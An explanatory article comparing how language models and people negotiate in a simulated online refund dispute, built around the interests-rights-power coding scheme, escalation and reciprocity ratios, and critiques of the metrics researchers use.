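# Cooperation, competition and escalation in language models' negotiations, compared with people's

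## Kinds of negotiation move and how escalation is counted

Brett (2007), in *Negotiating Globally*, defines negotiation as the way people with conflicting interests decide who gets what, or how they will work together later. Much of it happens in words, and large language models (programs trained on huge amounts of text to generate text, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude) can now negotiate on either side. Researchers have had them haggle over prices, argue over refunds and play national leaders in fictional nuclear crises, against one another and against people. To compare models with people, researchers often label what each speaker does in each turn using a small set of moves, such as offers, concessions and threats.

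Suppose an online seller gets this message: "You sent me the wrong shirt and lied about it. Refund me or everyone will hear what a crook you are." The seller could offer a compromise ("I'm sorry it isn't the shirt you wanted. Would half your money back help?") or answer with a threat ("The listing was clear and all sales are final. Call me a crook again and I'll report you."). Language models differ in which kind of reply they tend to send. In the simulated disputes in *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o mini turned hostile fairly readily and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet hardly ever did. How hostile a model appears also depends a good deal on what the person or program doing the counting treats as hostile.

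### Interests, rights and power

The scheme behind these dispute studies grew out of work on recurring conflicts, many of them between employers and workers. Ury, Brett and Goldberg wrote *Getting Disputes Resolved* (1988) for managers and consultants who design procedures for handling such conflicts, with coal mining as the worked case. They distinguished three ways to end a dispute. The two sides can reconcile their interests (the needs and worries behind what they ask for), determine who is right, or determine who is more powerful.

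In *Planning a Constructive Confrontation Strategy*, Burgess and Burgess quote the book's definitions. Rights are independent standards, either written into law or contract or socially accepted, like precedent or seniority. Power, used more narrowly than in everyday speech, means coercion, the ability to make someone act against their will, as with a strike or an exchange of threats. Ury and colleagues concluded that reconciling interests takes fewer resources and gives better results than settling who is right, though they also wanted rights procedures and power procedures that use few resources to be available. Later writers call this the interests-rights-power (IRP) framework.

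That theory is about procedures, but applying it to a conversation means labelling sentences, and many sentences in a quarrel don't concern interests, rights or power. Shaikh, Chai and colleagues (2023) make this point in *Rehearsal*, which describes a system for practising arguments with a simulated opponent. They took their eight labels from Brett, Shapiro and Lytle (1998), who had added proposals, statements of fact and other moves to the three categories in *Breaking the Bonds of Reciprocity in Negotiation*. Kwon and colleagues use the same eight plus a label for everything else. Here are the nine labels, with examples from the shirt dispute.

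| Group | Label | What the speaker does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | Proposal | Suggests a concrete solution | "How about half your money back?" |
| Cooperative | Concession | Gives up an earlier position in response to a proposal | "Fine, I'll refund you after all." |
| Cooperative | Interests | Mentions or asks about needs and concerns | "It was a birthday present, so I need it sorted this week." |
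| Cooperative | Positive expectations | Points to a shared goal or a good outcome | "We both want this settled today." |
| Neutral | Facts | Gives or requests information | "The parcel left here on Monday." |
| Neutral | Procedural | Opens or organises the conversation | "Can we do the refund first and the reviews after?" |
| Competitive | Rights | Appeals to rules, norms or fairness | "Our policy allows no refunds on sale items." |
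| Competitive | Power | Threatens or accuses | "You are a liar, and I'll tell every seller on the site." |
| Residual | Residual | Thanks, apologises, affirms | "Sorry." "OK, I will." |

Some of the boundaries are less obvious than they look in the table. Kwon and colleagues used another language model, GPT-4o, to do the labelling, and instructed it not to count a bare demand as a statement of interests. "I want a refund" therefore qualifies only if the speaker adds a reason, such as the birthday. An apology is residual, so it doesn't count as cooperative. The power category has widened since 1988 to include accusations as well as threats, so "you are a liar" now belongs to the same category as "I will sue you".

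A competitive move can be harmless. A shop assistant who politely explains the refund policy has made one, because any appeal to a rule counts as a rights move, and rights moves count as competitive. Read literally, the definition even covers an assistant who tells the customer that the law entitles them to their money back. "Drop your review, pay the postage and you can have a tenner", on the other hand, counts as cooperative because it is a proposal. Lytle, Brett and Shapiro (1999), in *Strategic Use of Interests, Rights, and Power to Resolve Disputes*, point out that talking about interests sometimes fails in a hard dispute, and they give advice on when rights and power work. They also say that focusing on rights will probably end with a winner and a loser, or with a compromise that misses gains both sides could have had. Still, you can't tell from a high competitive count alone whether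 a negotiator is a bully or a clerk who knows the rules.

The labels also contain mistakes. Three people first tried to label 25 human dialogues but agreed too seldom, so Kwon and colleagues had them mark GPT-4o's labels right or wrong instead. This is easier, but it probably biases people towards accepting the existing label. GPT-4o's final labels matched the corrected ones 81 per cent of the time. Studying replies requires correct labels for both a move and the reply to it, and if errors were independent, only about two-thirds of pairs would have both (0.81 × 0.81 ≈ 0.66). The actual effect is smaller, because mistaking rights for power makes no difference when both count as competitive.

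### Disputes, deals and repeated bargaining

How much harm a competitive move does depends partly on whether the two sides are settling a dispute or making a deal. Rakshit, Hale and colleagues (2025), in *Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution*, say that a dispute arises when one party to a relationship makes a claim and the other rejects it. Deal-making concerns a possible future exchange. Hale, Rakshit and colleagues (2025), in *KODIS*, a paper on a corpus of human disputes of the same name, emphasize the alternatives each side has if the talks fail. A car buyer who dislikes one dealer can try another. A buyer who received the wrong shirt has already paid the seller, and is left with options like those Brett lists for a bad shipment from a supplier: mediation, arbitration or court.

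Hale and colleagues cite earlier studies in which anger led a partner in deal-making to compromise, and others in which it led the other side of a dispute to escalate. They say disputants dig in and then try to overpower each other with appeals to justice or threats of harm. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) draws the same contrast and notes that researchers study deal-making more often. Disputes also seem harder to settle. Rakshit and colleagues report that 19 per cent of the KODIS disputes ended without agreement, against 3 per cent of negotiations in CaSiNo, a deal-making corpus, though the two tasks differ in other ways too. Findings about models that trade goods may therefore not hold for models that argue over a refund.

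The line between deals and disputes isn't sharp. In an earlier edition of her book, Brett describes a deal in which the oil company BP bought a tenth of Sidanko, a Russian competitor. BP then claimed more control over the management, and when Sidanko's side rejected the claims, the deal led to a dispute.

"Repeated" bargaining also has two meanings. It can mean many rounds inside one negotiation, where a round is one message from each side. Brett describes haggling over a brass incense burner in a Chinese market. She offered half the asking price, the shopkeeper came down, she came up, she started to walk out, he followed her with a new price, and they split the difference. This was one negotiation, and presumably neither expected another. "Repeated" can also mean that the same parties meet again. When Brett bought thirty pumpkins from a Madame Petit in a French village for a school Halloween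 party, she didn't push for a discount because haggling wasn't the custom there, she had no good alternative, and she thought the school might want to buy pumpkins from Madame Petit another year.

The distinction between behaviour within one negotiation and behaviour across several matters more for language models than for people, because people remember earlier negotiations. When two models negotiate again, they have no record of the last time unless the experimenter puts one in the prompt or gives them some other form of memory. A model could retaliate throughout a twenty-round negotiation and not retaliate for any of it in the next.

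### Four ratios and a worked dialogue

Within a single negotiation, the labels give a strategy distribution, the share of a speaker's moves in each category. Kwon and colleagues summarise it with a competitive or cooperative ratio. They also use three measures of how a speaker responds to the other side's last turn: reciprocity, escalation and de-escalation. For escalation and de-escalation, they group cooperative, neutral and residual moves as "non-competitive".

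Suppose the shirt dispute has eight turns, each with one label. The buyer threatens a bad review (power), and the seller replies that all sales are final (rights). The buyer describes what the listing showed (facts), and the seller cites the policy again (rights). The buyer suggests a half refund (proposal), and the seller, who had refused any refund, agrees (concession). The buyer then threatens the review anyway (power), and the seller offers a full refund if the buyer doesn't post it (proposal).

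| Measure | Formula | The seller's score |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive ratio | Speaker's competitive turns ÷ all the speaker's turns | 2 ÷ 4 = 50% |
| Cooperative ratio | Speaker's cooperative turns ÷ all the speaker's turns | 2 ÷ 4 = 50% |
| Competitive reciprocity | Competitive replies to the partner's competitive turns ÷ the partner's competitive turns | 1 ÷ 2 = 50% |
| Cooperative reciprocity | Cooperative replies to the partner's cooperative turns ÷ the partner's cooperative turns | 1 ÷ 1 = 100% |
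| Escalation ratio | Competitive replies to the partner's non-competitive turns ÷ the partner's non-competitive turns | 1 ÷ 2 = 50% |
| De-escalation ratio | Non-competitive replies to the partner's competitive turns ÷ the partner's competitive turns | 1 ÷ 2 = 50% |

The buyer makes two threats. The seller answers one by citing the rule about final sales and the other with an offer, so competitive reciprocity and de-escalation are both 50 per cent. The buyer's non-competitive turns are a statement of facts and a proposal. The seller answers the facts by citing policy and the proposal with a concession, so the escalation ratio is also 50 per cent. The proposal is the buyer's only cooperative turn, because stating facts counts as neutral. The seller reciprocated the proposal, so cooperative reciprocity is 100 per cent, based on one reply.

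Percentages like that are unreliable in a single conversation and become meaningful only over hundreds of dialogues. The human disputes in *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) averaged about five and a half rounds, so a speaker may face only one or two threats in a whole conversation. If a speaker's partner never turns competitive, the speaker's de-escalation ratio is undefined (zero divided by zero).

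Competitive reciprocity and de-escalation add up to 100 per cent here because each turn has exactly one label, so every answer to a threat is either competitive or non-competitive. Real turns can have several labels, because the annotators in both studies split turns into units of one subject and one verb. The instructions printed in the 2025 paper include a turn that proposes a compromise and then threatens to fire the other person, which gets two labels, proposal and power. The worked dialogue could end similarly, with the seller offering the full refund and adding that otherwise a lawyer will be in touch. That turn would answer the buyer's threat both competitively and non-competitively. If it counted as both, competitive reciprocity would rise to 2 ÷ 2, de-escalation would stay at 1 ÷ 2, and the two would sum to 150 per cent. Giving each turn one overall label would bring the sum back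 to 100 per cent, but it would ignore half of what the seller wrote.

The last move of a dialogue also complicates the count, because it gets no reply. In the worked dialogue, the buyer never answers the seller's last offer. Read literally, the formula includes that offer in the denominator, so the buyer's escalation ratio is 50 per cent. If the offer is left out, the ratio is 100 per cent (1 ÷ 1), because the buyer answered the seller's only other concession with a threat. Likewise, if an unanswered final threat is counted, reciprocity and de-escalation add up to less than 100 per cent.

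A distribution of strategies is easier to compute than measures based on replies, but it doesn't show which move each reply answered. For example, two sellers, Ana and Ben, might each face a buyer who alternates threats with proposals. Ana answers every threat by citing the refund policy, which is an appeal to rights, and every proposal with a proposal of her own. Ben does the reverse. After ten replies, each has made five appeals to rights and five proposals, so their strategy distributions are identical. But Ana's competitive reciprocity is 100 per cent and her escalation ratio is zero, while Ben's competitive reciprocity is zero and his escalation ratio is 100 per cent.

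There is some evidence that this pattern of replies matters when people negotiate. Shaikh and colleagues, drawing on the older conflict literature, describe a spiral in which one threat tends to provoke another and cooperation gets steadily harder to recover. Brett and colleagues found that extreme, one-sided outcomes were more common when negotiators more often answered each other's contentious messages in kind, and that several ways of replying could stop such a spiral. The link with outcomes is a correlation, and negotiators may well become contentious because they see a lopsided deal coming.

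None of the ratios measures severity, although in everyday speech a quarrel escalates when it gets worse. One human dialogue that Rakshit and colleagues print escalates in this sense, moving from a request for a refund to an accusation of lying and then to threats to report the other side for fraud and to the Attorney General, after which the seller walks away. The formulas count a threat that answers an accusation as competitive reciprocity. They count a threat to sue that answers a mild reference to the rules the same way, even though the framework puts rights and power in separate categories. The escalation ratio counts only competitive replies to non-competitive turns, including a courteous "our policy doesn't allow it" in reply to a question. A flat denial of the facts right after a threat counts towards de-escalation.

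Other researchers define escalation differently. *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026) counts conflict escalation when one agent sends a confrontational signal and its opponent then raises a numerical demand. Under the IRP coding, that higher demand might well count as a proposal, and the reply would then count as de-escalation.

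## KODIS, a corpus of human disputes, and what it shows about escalation

A model's escalation ratio is hard to interpret without the human ratio from the same dispute. Kwon and colleagues took their human data from KODIS (short for KObe DISpute). Hale and colleagues collected this corpus between November 2023 and June 2024 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The 4,061 participants came from more than 75 countries, and each played the buyer or the seller in a typed argument about a basketball jersey.

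### The jersey and the points

The two players read different stories. In the buyer's story, the buyer has a terminally ill nephew who adores the basketball player Kobe Bryant, and pays $75 for a replica jersey that the site clearly advertises as Bryant's. A jersey with another player's name arrives. The seller replies that the listing was for a Los Angeles Lakers jersey, not a specific player's, and that all sales are final. The buyer then notices that Bryant's name is gone from the site. In the seller's story, the site never promised a particular player, and this customer has already had trouble with another seller and is probably trying to get a lower price. By the time the two meet, each has posted a review attacking the other. The scenario lets both players honestly believe that the other is lying. Brett, who had worked on the interests-rights-power framework since the 1980s, helped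 design it to provoke strong emotions.

Before the chat, each person divides 100 points among four things they might want. The buyer's list has a refund, an apology, the removal of the seller's review, and keeping the buyer's own review online. The seller's list presumably mirrors it, with refusing the refund instead of getting one. Many negotiation experiments tell people what to value, but Hale and colleagues let participants choose so that cultural differences in priorities could show up. One participant wanted to keep a bad review online because the other party was "a crook and will defraud others".

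Everyone earned $3.50 for taking part, plus a bonus of up to $3 in proportion to the points they won. A partial refund counted for half. The players took turns, with the buyer first, and after eight messages either could submit a final offer or walk away. If one walked away, both got 70 cents instead of the bonus.

Suppose a buyer puts 70 points on the refund and 10 on each of the other items. The seller puts 70 on getting the buyer's review removed, and 10 each on refusing the refund, keeping the seller's own review online and receiving an apology.

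| Outcome | Buyer's points | Seller's points | Buyer's bonus | Seller's bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refund, both reviews stay, no apologies | 10 | 20 | $0.30 | $0.60 |
| No refund, both reviews go, no apologies | 10 | 80 | $0.30 | $2.40 |
| Half refund, both reviews go, no apologies | 45 | 75 | $1.35 | $2.25 |
| Full refund, both reviews go, both apologise | 90 | 80 | $2.70 | $2.40 |
| Someone walks away | – | – | $0.70 | $0.70 |

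Both players can do better than the compromise of a half refund with both reviews removed. If the seller gives a full refund instead, the seller loses 5 points and the buyer gains 35. If they also exchange apologies, each gains 10, because players earn points for receiving an apology and lose none for making one. Together, these changes raise their combined score from 120 to 170.

Hale and colleagues measure the room for trades like this as one minus the cosine similarity of the two lists of points. In this example, multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives 1,600 (70 × 10 + 10 × 70 + 10 × 10 + 10 × 10). Dividing that by the product of the two lists' vector lengths (5,200) and subtracting the result from one gives 0.69. Two people with identical priorities would score zero. A high score means only that a good trade exists, and the players still have to find it while accusing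 each other of fraud.

The 70 cents for leaving is 23 per cent of $3, so anyone offered a deal worth fewer than about 23 points earns more by leaving. Some people who walked away may therefore have lost nothing, though Hale and colleagues call it remarkable that people gave up a cash bonus over a pretend dispute. In one hostile dialogue they print, the players trade insults, the buyer submits an agreement in which neither side gives anything, the seller proposes that both delete their reviews, and the buyer walks away. A buyer with the points in the example would have earned 30 cents from the seller's offer and 70 cents from leaving. Perhaps few people worked this out, because the screen they saw just before the negotiation had a warning about deductions from the $3 but no mention of the 70 cents.

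### Anger and impasse

About 18 per cent of the disputes between people ended in impasse, against 3.5 per cent of the negotiations in CaSiNo, where pairs of campers divide up food, water and firewood. (Rakshit and colleagues' figure of 19 per cent comes from their follow-up study of 2,025 conversations.) Hale and colleagues adapted their method from CaSiNo's, so the procedures are similar, but KODIS players learn at the start that the other side has cheated them and insulted them in public, while the campers have no such history. The gap may exist because disputants can't switch to another partner, as the theory of disputes suggests, or simply because people who have just been insulted are harder to satisfy. A deal-making task with an equally insulting story would help to separate the two explanations.

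After the chat, participants rated how much frustration each side had expressed. Rakshit and colleagues report that in the quarter of disputes with the highest frustration ratings, 33 per cent ended without agreement, compared with 6 per cent in the quarter with the lowest. But participants already knew the outcome when they gave these ratings, and a failed negotiation probably seems more frustrating in hindsight.

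The turn-by-turn evidence avoids that problem. Both research teams had GPT-4o read each turn along with the conversation so far and score it from 0 to 1 for anger and several other emotions. Buyers started out angrier than sellers whether or not the pair later agreed, but the disputes diverged almost immediately after the first round. In those that ended in impasse, sellers returned the buyer's anger and buyers became angrier still, while in those that ended in agreement, sellers mostly didn't return it and buyers calmed down. Sellers in the successful disputes also showed more compassion at the start, and buyers responded with compassion. Rakshit and colleagues think research on disputes has paid too little attention to this second pattern.

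Sellers in KODIS weren't randomly assigned to be calm or angry, so the data can't establish that a seller can rescue a dispute by staying calm, though that may be true. A buyer who opens with a reasonable offer makes it easier for the seller to stay calm and also makes agreement more likely. The curves are also averages over conversations grouped by how they ended, so they don't show which reply followed which angry turn, as a reciprocity ratio would. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* cites an earlier study of mediated online disputes in which people generally answered anger with anger, but vulnerable disputants often didn't. Some of the calm sellers in KODIS may likewise have stayed calm because they felt they were in a weak position.

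Anger is also different from a competitive move, since someone can calmly appeal to rights by saying "Our policy is that all sales are final." But the two overlap in these data, partly because of the prompt the researchers gave GPT-4o. Its labelled example of pure anger was a threat to report the other party to the authorities, which would count as a power move under the IRP coding. So the apparent spiral of anger is probably due in part to people exchanging threats.

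### What expressed emotion predicts

The most striking percentages in the two papers concern how people felt about the dispute afterwards rather than whether they reached agreement. Participants filled in the Subjective Value Inventory, a questionnaire about the result, the fairness of the process, the relationship with the other party and the respondent's self-image (for example, whether they had lost face). Hale and colleagues used linear regressions to predict these answers from the emotion scores in a random sample of 406 conversations. Emotion explained almost half of the variance between participants in their feelings about the process and about their partner.

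In Rakshit and colleagues' analysis by role, the figure of nearly a half applies to buyers' feelings about the process and the relationship. The average over all four parts of the questionnaire was 27 per cent. In an earlier study of CaSiNo, recognised anger explained only about 5 per cent of the variance in satisfaction, and Rakshit and colleagues take the contrast as a sign that emotion matters more in disputes. Some of the difference comes from the labelling. T5, the older language model used in the CaSiNo study, labelled "I have proof, and you're not willing to look at it" as joy, and when they applied it to KODIS, the average fell from 27 to 11 per cent.

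The regressions use emotion averaged over the whole conversation, including the final turns, when people can see how things are going, so "predict" slightly overstates what they do. Forecasting an impasse after two or three messages would be harder and more useful. The project's page, USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Conflict Scenario*, reports models that can do this early in a dispute, but gives no accuracy figures.

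The link between emotion and satisfaction also varies by country. Hale and colleagues fitted their regression to half of the disputes between two Americans and tested it on other disputes. It explained 24 per cent of the variance in other American disputes, 21 per cent in Canadian ones, 19 per cent in British ones and 14 per cent in Mexican ones, but only 5 per cent when both players were South African. For South Africans paired with someone from another country, it explained 16 per cent. Hale and colleagues say that GPT-4o may misread South Africans' anger, or that anger may play a different role in disputes between them, but their data can't be used to distinguish these explanations.

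### How people answered threats in the 1998 experiment

Brett, Shapiro and Lytle had earlier studied what disputants said, whereas the KODIS papers concentrate on the emotion disputants expressed. According to *The Need to Standardly Assess How Dispute-resolvers Reach Agreement*, the three researchers audio-recorded a simulated dispute, transcribed the conversations and analysed what both parties said. Agreements served both sides better when a larger share of the talk was about interests and a smaller share about rights or power. A summary of their 1999 essay, the American College of Chest Physicians' *Strategic use of Interests, Rights and Power*, describes the simulation as a negotiation between two companies called Rapid and Scott.

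Brett and colleagues tested three strategies for breaking a spiral, and the results supported their hypotheses. The most interesting finding for anyone counting moves is that negotiators could appeal to rights or make a threat without the usual escalation if they also raised interests in the same remark. In the jersey dispute, the seller might write, "The listing didn't name a player, and I'm not obliged to refund you. But when does your nephew need the right one?" The later advice follows from this finding. It says that negotiators should not answer one contentious remark with another or, if they do appeal to rights or power, should add a proposal that addresses the other side's interests. Lytle and colleagues also describe negotiations as cycling between interests, rights and power, so one threat in the middle doesn't necessarily mean the conversation will fail.

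The ratios work badly for any turn with two labels, including mixed remarks. If the buyer had just asked a polite question, the seller's message would raise the seller's escalation ratio, even though the 1998 study found that kind of message helpful. The KODIS anger curves don't help much either, because they can't show whether the successful sellers avoided citing the rules or cited them kindly.

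The two bodies of work also measure different kinds of failure. Brett and colleagues linked reciprocated contention to one-sided agreements, while in KODIS returned anger is linked to reaching no agreement. These findings are compatible, but neither replicates the other. *The Need to Standardly Assess How Dispute-resolvers Reach Agreement* reports no known attempt to replicate and extend the 1998 results, and it presents a new measure of interests, rights and power remarks, developed partly so that findings could accumulate.

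### How good a baseline KODIS is

KODIS is large, but every dispute in it is about the same jersey, and Hale and colleagues warn against generalising from a single artificial scenario to real disputes. The participants were anonymous strangers working for pay. Disputes are supposed to differ from deals because the parties are already tied to each other, but here the tie exists only in the instructions. It is hard to say whether these conditions make escalation more or less likely. Anonymous participants face few consequences for being rude, but they also have less at stake, since none of them has really lost $75 or has to disappoint a dying nephew.

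The eight-message rule affects the human figures as well. The disputes in the follow-up study averaged 10.7 turns, so many must have ended soon after the rule allowed it. Without it, some pairs might have settled in four messages, and some buyers might have walked out after two. Any comparison of how long models and people argue therefore partly reflects this rule.

The corpus covers more than 75 countries, but unevenly. Hale and colleagues' counts by country add up to 1,656 pairs of people, plus 749 participants who played against GPT-4 because no human partner turned up in time. In 826 of the human pairs, just under half, both players were American. The collection has since grown to more than 7,000 participants from 77 countries, with a focus on the United States and China.

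Hale and colleagues built the study around a theory that cultures differ in how people take an insult. According to the theory, people in dignity cultures see their worth as their own and may shrug the insult off. In honour cultures, people have to defend their worth, perhaps with open anger. In face cultures, worth also depends on others, but retaliating damages it further, so people may stop showing emotion altogether. Participants answered an 18-item questionnaire on these attitudes. The American answers resembled those from Britain, Canada, Germany and the Netherlands, while Mexico's were closer to those from Poland, Greece and Turkey. If the theory is right, a model that always stays calm when insulted could behave much like people in one country and very differently from people in another.

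The emotion labels are decent but not as good as asking people. GPT-4o's anger scores correlated at 0.54 with the frustration that participants reported, where 1 would be a perfect match. Rakshit and colleagues also collected 336 human ratings of 100 sampled utterances, with at least two ratings for each. GPT-4o and three other recent language models generally matched these ratings better than T5 did. The other three models' labels also explained participants' feelings better than T5's, so the findings don't depend on GPT-4o alone. But all the human labellers were in the United States, so their ratings don't resolve the doubt about South African and Mexican anger. Kwon and colleagues used a different classifier to measure anger in the 2025 comparison with models, so their human anger scores aren't interchangeable with those in the KODIS papers.

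Both model comparisons use only 248 English conversations between two people, about 15 per cent of the human pairs in Hale and colleagues' count. The researchers selected conversations with complete personality data for both people, because they gave each simulated negotiator a personality profile drawn from the human distribution. The subset is therefore not a random sample. People walked away from 13 per cent of these conversations, against 18 per cent in the whole corpus. With 248 conversations, the gap is about two standard errors, so it could be due to chance, but the people in the subset may also be a little more peaceable than the rest.

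In the 2026 comparison, Kwon and colleagues found no personality trait that significantly predicted a person's score or their chance of staying in the negotiation. People high in neuroticism (a tendency to worry and get upset) were less likely to accept an offer, though, and their partners were more likely to. Buyers finished about six points ahead of sellers, other things equal. The human data for any comparison of how disputes break down come from only about 32 conversations, 13 per cent of the 248.

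## Which moves four models make in the KODIS dispute

Kwon and colleagues (2025) compared the 248 human conversations with 1,000 disputes between language models. They used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model argued about the jersey 250 times, with one copy as the buyer and another as the seller. No model faced a different model or a person, so every result describes a pair of identical models rather than a single negotiator. A model with a slight tendency to threaten may look much worse when its opponent shares it.

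All four models date from early 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones. Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the comparison with later models. *PieArena* (2026) covers GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but in other negotiation scenarios. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* also uses the jersey dispute, but with a model as the mediator. In their 2026 follow-up, Kwon and colleagues kept Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash and added GPT-4o mini, which is older than GPT-4.1.

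### Personality profiles and prompts

Kwon and colleagues drew the personality profiles from the human distribution. In each profile, every Big Five trait (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness) was positive or negative and had one of three strengths. The researchers turned each profile into 15 adjectives, three per trait, adding "very" for a strong trait and "a bit" for a weak one.

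In the 2026 study, the profiles don't seem to have affected the choice of moves much, since the mix looked similar whichever trait was high, for both people and models. But more agreeable negotiators scored lower with all three models, while no trait predicted people's scores.

The rest of the prompt may have mattered more. It gave each model its side of the story and the importance of each of five issues (the refund, the two reviews and the two apologies). The version in the 2026 paper also includes sample dialogues and instructions to always offer a clear trade-off when rejecting an offer, to change strategy if the other side flatly refuses something, and to negotiate over at least three issues. The 2025 prompt also has negotiation guidelines, which the paper doesn't print but which were probably similar. The human players presumably got no such coaching. If models propose and concede more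 than people do, that may be partly because the prompt instructed them to. Differences between the models are harder to explain this way, because all of them had the same instructions.

### What each model did with its turns

The 2025 paper shows the share of each move as bars without numbers. Its text describes only Claude's mix of moves, which it calls close to people's, including in facts and power. The 2026 follow-up gives percentages in a heat map, with a separate row for speakers high in each of the five traits. The table below averages those five rows, so its figures are approximate, and it includes GPT-4o mini instead of the two GPT-4.1 models.

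| Move | People | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | 21% | 32% | 47% | 28% |
| Concession | 9% | 15% | 11% | 16% |
| Interests | 11% | 19% | 5% | 12% |
| Positive expectations | 3% | 1% | 0% | 5% |
| Facts | 22% | 20% | 2% | 3% |
| Procedural | 4% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Rights | 8% | 4% | 2% | 14% |
| Power | 5% | 4% | 12% | 5% |
| Residual | 16% | 7% | 21% | 13% |

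(Rounding means that the columns don't all add up to exactly 100.)

All three models cooperated much more than people, at least as the IRP coding defines cooperation. Cooperative moves made up 66 per cent of Claude's total, 63 per cent of Gemini's and 61 per cent of GPT-4o mini's, against 44 per cent of people's. People spent about a quarter of their moves on facts and procedure, such as arguing over what the listing had shown. Gemini and GPT-4o mini mostly skipped such moves, but Claude didn't, and this was the main way it resembled people. Only 7 per cent of Claude's moves were competitive, about half the share among people.

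Competitive moves made up 14 per cent of Gemini's moves, almost the same as people's 13 per cent. But most of Gemini's were threats and accusations, while people more often appealed to rules or fairness. GPT-4o mini competed most, at 19 per cent, and about three-quarters of its competitive moves were appeals to rules or fairness.

The models also ordered their moves differently from people. People typically began with facts, then turned to interests, proposals and concessions, and ended with more residual moves such as thanks and apologies. Most of the models opened with proposals and began conceding earlier than people did. Claude came closest to the human order, using fewer facts and more interests and concessions as the dispute went on. Kwon and colleagues interpret the models' early concessions as premature accommodation, but a prompt that requires a trade-off with every rejection would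 make even a stubborn negotiator concede early.

### Jensen-Shannon divergence and the strategic behavior gap

To reduce a comparison of nine percentages to one number, the 2025 study uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how different two distributions are. Take two conversations, and let p and q be the shares of their moves that fall in each category. For each category, let m be the average of p and q. Then

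divergence = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m),

where Σ means adding up over the categories, and a category with a share of zero adds nothing to its sum. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. Two conversations with identical shares have a divergence of 0, and two with no category in common have a divergence of 1.

Kwon and colleagues averaged this over pairs of human conversations, which gave 0.127, and then over pairs of one model conversation and one human conversation. They call the absolute difference between the two averages the strategic behavior gap. The gap was 0.018 for Claude, 0.102 for Gemini, 0.103 for GPT-4.1 and 0.125 for GPT-4.1-mini. They conclude that Claude's strategy was the most human-like of the four.

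The gaps are absolute differences, so they don't show whether a model's average divergence from people was above or below the human average of 0.127. Gemini's must have been above it, at 0.229 (0.127 + 0.102), because the alternative, 0.025 (0.127 − 0.102), is too low to be possible. The square root of the divergence obeys the triangle inequality, so a model's average can't be less than a quarter of the human average, or about 0.032. Gemini and the two GPT-4.1 models were therefore nearly twice as far from people as people were from each other. For Claude, both 0.145 and 0.109 are possible, so its conversations may have been slightly further from the typical human conversation than another person's would be, or slightly closer.

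A more serious problem is that a model can get a gap of zero while behaving very differently from people. In an invented example, half of all human dialogues are wholly cooperative and half are wholly competitive. Two human dialogues picked at random are of the same kind half the time (divergence 0) and of opposite kinds half the time (divergence 1), so the human average is 0.5 bits. We can compare four imaginary models with these people.

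| Imaginary model | Average divergence from people | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Wholly cooperative in half its dialogues, wholly competitive in the other half | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always cooperates | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always competes | 0.5 | 0 |
| Mixes both equally in every dialogue | 0.31 | 0.19 |

The first model behaves exactly as people do, so its score of zero is correct. A model that never competes and a model that always competes also score zero, because each matches half of the people perfectly and differs completely from the rest. The model that mixes the two has the same overall shares as people, half cooperative and half competitive, but it gets the worst score. This is because it is closer to the average person than people are to one another, and the measure counts that as a departure from human behaviour.

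A low gap therefore shows that a random dialogue by the model is about as far from a random human dialogue as two human dialogues are from each other. It doesn't show that the model makes each move as often as people do, or that its dialogues vary as much as theirs. The measure is still of some use, because real disputes are less extreme than the constructed ones. The percentages from 2026 also put Claude nearest to people, but they make it look less near, since a negotiator with half the human share of competitive moves and one and a half times the human share of cooperative ones is recognisably different.

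Measuring the divergence between the model's overall shares and people's would help to separate these cases, as would measuring the average divergence between two dialogues by the same model. The second number would be zero for the imaginary model that always cooperates. Kwon and colleagues made this second kind of comparison for anger and found that models' disputes varied less than people's.

The length of a dialogue also affects the measure. Someone who cooperates half the time on average might make seven cooperative moves out of ten in one dispute and four in the next, so some of the 0.127 divergence between people is due to chance. Chance has less effect in longer dialogues. Gemini's dialogues were about twice as long as people's, which should have made its divergence from them a little smaller, not larger.

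The paper also marks all four gaps as highly statistically significant, including Claude's 0.018. But the 248 human dialogues form 30,628 pairs, and if the test treated those pairs as independent observations, almost any difference would have come out significant.

### Walk-aways, length and scores

Claude's dialogues ended very differently from people's, despite its small gap. The table shows the outcomes, the gap and the average anger score, which runs from 0 to 1.

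| | Strategic behavior gap | Walked away | Average rounds | Average difference between the two scores | Anger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 13% | 5.5 | 33.9 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.018 | 0% | 7.3 | 34.5 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.102 | 53% | 11.6 | 13.5 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.103 | 22% | 6.6 | 19.6 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.125 | 18% | 8.3 | 25.1 | 0.47 |

More than half of Gemini's disputes ended with someone walking away, and essentially none of Claude's did. Both rates differ from people's 13 per cent by far more than chance could produce in 250 disputes. GPT-4.1's rate of 22 per cent is probably a real difference from people as well. GPT-4.1-mini had the worst strategic behavior gap but the walk-away rate closest to people's. Its 18 per cent isn't clearly different from 13, and it equals the rate in the whole KODIS corpus.

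People also had reasons to stay or leave that the models lacked. A person who walked away still got 70 cents, and a person who kept arguing was spending unpaid time. For a model, neither money nor time is at stake unless the prompt brings it in. That could explain why all four models argued for longer than people, though it can't explain why Gemini's disputes went on for so long and then failed so often. (The paper's text names Claude as having the fewest rounds of the four, but its own figures give that place to GPT-4.1.)

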